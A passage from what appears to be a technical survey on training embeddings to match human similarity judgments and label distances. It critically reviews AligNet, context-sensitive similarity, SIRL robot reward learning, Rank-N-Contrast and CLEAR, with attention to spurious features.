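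Training on human judgments can also make a network worse. Networks fine-tuned directly on the THINGS choices almost always had lower one-shot accuracy on ImageNet than the original networks. They also matched people's choices less well than networks trained with AligNet, which suggests that they had overfitted to the few images in THINGS. Training on random triplets gave consistently lower one-shot accuracy than training on triplets with two images from the same group. Groups based on ImageNet's own labels worked as well as the teacher's groups.

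### When similarity depends on context

AligNet gives each image a fixed position in its embedding space, but people's similarity judgments change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When people also saw a picture of a deer, they grouped the cart with the dog and picked the canoe as the odd one out.

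Their model calculates the similarity of images i and j in the context of image c as

s = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

where x_i and x_j are embeddings of length 1, and a small network computes the matrix A_c from the context image. The matrix gives some directions more weight than others. Suppose one coordinate represents animals and the other vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). With equal weights, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight on animals, the similarity to the dog becomes 1.2 and the canoe is the odd one out.

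Context improved accuracy by up to 15% over a version of the model without it, for both ordinary networks and those fine-tuned with AligNet. But the way the researchers constructed the triplets favours this result. In the original experiment, people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers made each triplet by combining those two with one of the six unchosen images, which they labelled as the odd one out. The correct answer therefore depended on the central image, which the version without context didn't receive.

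The result still illustrates a difficulty with using a single content metric. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea that similarity is distance in a metric space, because people's judgments depend on context and can change when the two items swap places. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can fit these judgments very well if each context has its own weights for the dimensions. Born and colleagues' model follows this approach, but within one context it still corresponds to a distance between embeddings, so it can represent the effect of the deer but not the effect of swapping the items. They tested agreement with people, not robustness to spurious features.

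### Similarity queries for robots

A robot can learn what someone wants by showing them pairs of movements and asking which they prefer. It uses the answers to estimate a reward function that scores new movements. The reward may wrongly depend on something that merely accompanied the preferred movements. For example, if every movement that kept a mug away from a laptop also held the mug high above the table, the learned reward might increase with the mug's height.

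*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to prevent this by first asking people which two of three movements are most similar, regardless of their preferences in any particular task. It trains an embedding on the answers with the triplet loss, using each of the two similar movements as the anchor in turn, and then learns each person's reward from that embedding. Two movements equally far from the laptop but at different heights should end up apart if height matters to people, and movements that differ only in irrelevant details should end up together.

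In simulation, a robot arm moved over a table with a laptop and a person nearby. Each movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, but only four features mattered: height above the table, whether the arm held its load upright, distance from the laptop, and distance from the person. A simulated user answered the queries by calculating distances between the true values of these features. With 1,000 queries, a linear model predicted the features more accurately from SIRL's embedding than from untrained embeddings or those trained on preferences or to reconstruct the movements. Rewards learned from SIRL's embedding also predicted new preferences better. With only 100 queries, SIRL's embedding had no advantage in learning rewards for the arm.

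An untrained random embedding often did better than one trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that training on preferences can pick up features that correlate with the answers but don't cause them. This fits the concern about spurious correlations, but the experiment didn't introduce a known spurious feature and then change it.

In a study with ten people, SIRL's embedding was twice as predictive of the true features as a random one. It also improved preference predictions, though less than in simulation. These predictions were about as good for people whose similarity judgments were not used in training as for those whose judgments were. Some participants found it hard to compare movements when both height and distance from the laptop changed, because they had to decide how much to weigh each.

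These comparisons don't isolate the effect of distances. SIRL and the preference-based methods used the same number of answers from people, but to different questions, and a similarity query may provide more information about all the features. The researchers also measured how well a linear model could recover the features, which doesn't test whether distances in the embedding match distances between movements.

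### Ranking examples by label distance

The distance between numerical labels provides a content metric without further human judgments. Ordinary training often doesn't make embedding distances follow this metric, since only the final prediction has to be close to the label. *Evaluating Rank-N-Contrast* (2024) similarly notes that SupCon, a contrastive method for labelled data, doesn't account for the continuity of labels such as age.

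Zha, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Rank-N-Contrast*, train an encoder to put inputs in the right order of distance. For an anchor i and another input j, let R_ij be the set of inputs whose labels are at least as far from the anchor's label as j's is. The loss is the average over all pairs of

−log [ exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖/τ) / Σ exp(−‖v_i − v_k‖/τ) ]

where v_i is the embedding of input i, the sum runs over every k in R_ij, and τ is a positive constant.

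Suppose the anchor is a photograph of a 20-year-old, and three other photographs show people aged 30, 0 and 70. The loss compares the 30-year-old with the baby and the 70-year-old, and then the baby with the 70-year-old. If their embeddings are at distances 1, 2 and 5 from the anchor and τ = 1, the average loss for this anchor is about 0.125. Doubling every distance lowers it to about 0.043. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the ranks further apart rather than making the distances equal to the differences in age.

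Zha and colleagues prove that, for any δ between 0 and 1, two conditions hold when the loss is close enough to its lower bound. Inputs at the same label distance from an anchor have embedding distances from it that differ by less than τδ, and an input with a more distant label is further away by more than τ/δ. These conditions are a strong form of the order that triplet accuracy tests, but they don't imply a scaled isometry, since the six-digit code for the months would also meet them at a large enough scale.

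Requiring almost equal embedding distances for equal label distances limits some spurious features. Suppose two webcams both took pictures at 10 °C, and the encoder places pictures from the same webcam 1 apart and pictures from different webcams 5 apart. From any one picture, the label distance to all the others is zero, so these separate clusters violate the requirement. But if one webcam recorded only cold days and the other only warm ones, they would share no labels, and the encoder could use the webcam to estimate the temperature. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a spurious correlation from a genuine one.

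After training the encoder, they froze it and trained a separate head to predict the label. The table compares the head's average error with that of a network trained in the ordinary way.

| Prediction | Ordinary training | Rank-N-Contrast | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age from photographs | 6.63 years | 6.14 years | 7% |
| Age from brain activity | 7.46 years | 6.97 years | 7% |
| Direction of gaze | 5.97 degrees | 5.27 degrees | 12% |
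| Temperature from webcams | 2.95 degrees | 2.86 degrees | 3% |

Zha and colleagues examined a known spurious feature in only one of these datasets, the webcam pictures. In a two-dimensional plot of pictures from ten webcams, embeddings from ordinary training formed clusters by webcam, while those from Rank-N-Contrast were arranged by temperature. But the plot used UMAP, which doesn't reliably preserve distances when it reduces many dimensions to two. The webcam dataset also had the smallest reduction in error. A more direct test would measure the error on pictures from a new webcam, or from one whose usual temperatures had changed.

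The evidence for general robustness is better. When the researchers applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to photographs of faces, the error grew less than with ordinary training. They also removed some age ranges from the training data. In one version, the error on the missing ages fell from 18.4 to 15.9 years, while the error on the other ages fell only from 10.8 to 10.5. We would expect this benefit from an embedding that places unseen values between the values on either side.

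The full loss compares each anchor with all 511 other inputs in a batch as possible partners. Using only the nearest 128, which enforces less of the order of distances, raised the average error on age from 6.14 to 6.46 years. Training the encoder further on the prediction task, which can disturb that order, also raised the error, to 6.36 years. These results suggest that the ordering helps ordinary prediction. They don't show that it causes the robustness, because both experiments used the standard test set and neither compared correct order with correctly proportioned distances.

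### Separating style without preserving distances

CLEAR reduces the influence of style without using a distance between labels. Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard (2025), in *CLEAR*, train an encoder that splits each embedding into a content part and a style part, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from both. The method needs labels for the content but not for the style. For each image, let p be the sum of exp(cosine similarity/τ) over images with the same label, and n the corresponding sum over images with other labels. The two parts have opposite losses:

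- content part: −log(p / (p + n))
- style part: −log(n / (p + n))

The content loss draws images with the same label together and pushes all other images away. It treats different labels alike, so a handwritten 3 doesn't have to be closer to a 4 than to a 9. The style loss discourages the style part from grouping images by label.

This study varied known styles directly, unlike most of the studies of similarity and label distance. In the main tests, each kind of content appeared in training with only some styles, and the test images combined it with others. The styles included the colour of handwritten digits, the medium of an image (photograph, painting or sketch), and the hair colour of celebrities. CLEAR improved classification of these unseen combinations and generally outperformed two older methods for separating content from style. In a medical dataset, when tested on images from a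 hospital that was not in the training data, it also detected tumours better than an ordinary network.

CLEAR doesn't use distances between different contents, so these gains are evidence that a model can rely less on a spurious feature without them, as the Lipschitz bound on the head suggests. The gains also don't depend on one formula for separating the parts, because several variants that removed label information from the style part in other ways performed about as well. Sun and colleagues also report ablations in which both losses improved the separation of content from style, but separation is a different measure from accuracy on unseen combinations.

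The method is weaker when style and label are strongly correlated. In last year's notices, the typeface reveals the half-year, so the style loss discourages the style part from encoding the typeface. The decoder still needs the typeface to reconstruct each notice, so storing it is left to the content part. A head that uses the content part could then rely on the typeface as before. The risk is smaller when each label appears with several styles, because the content loss draws together images with the same label whatever their style.
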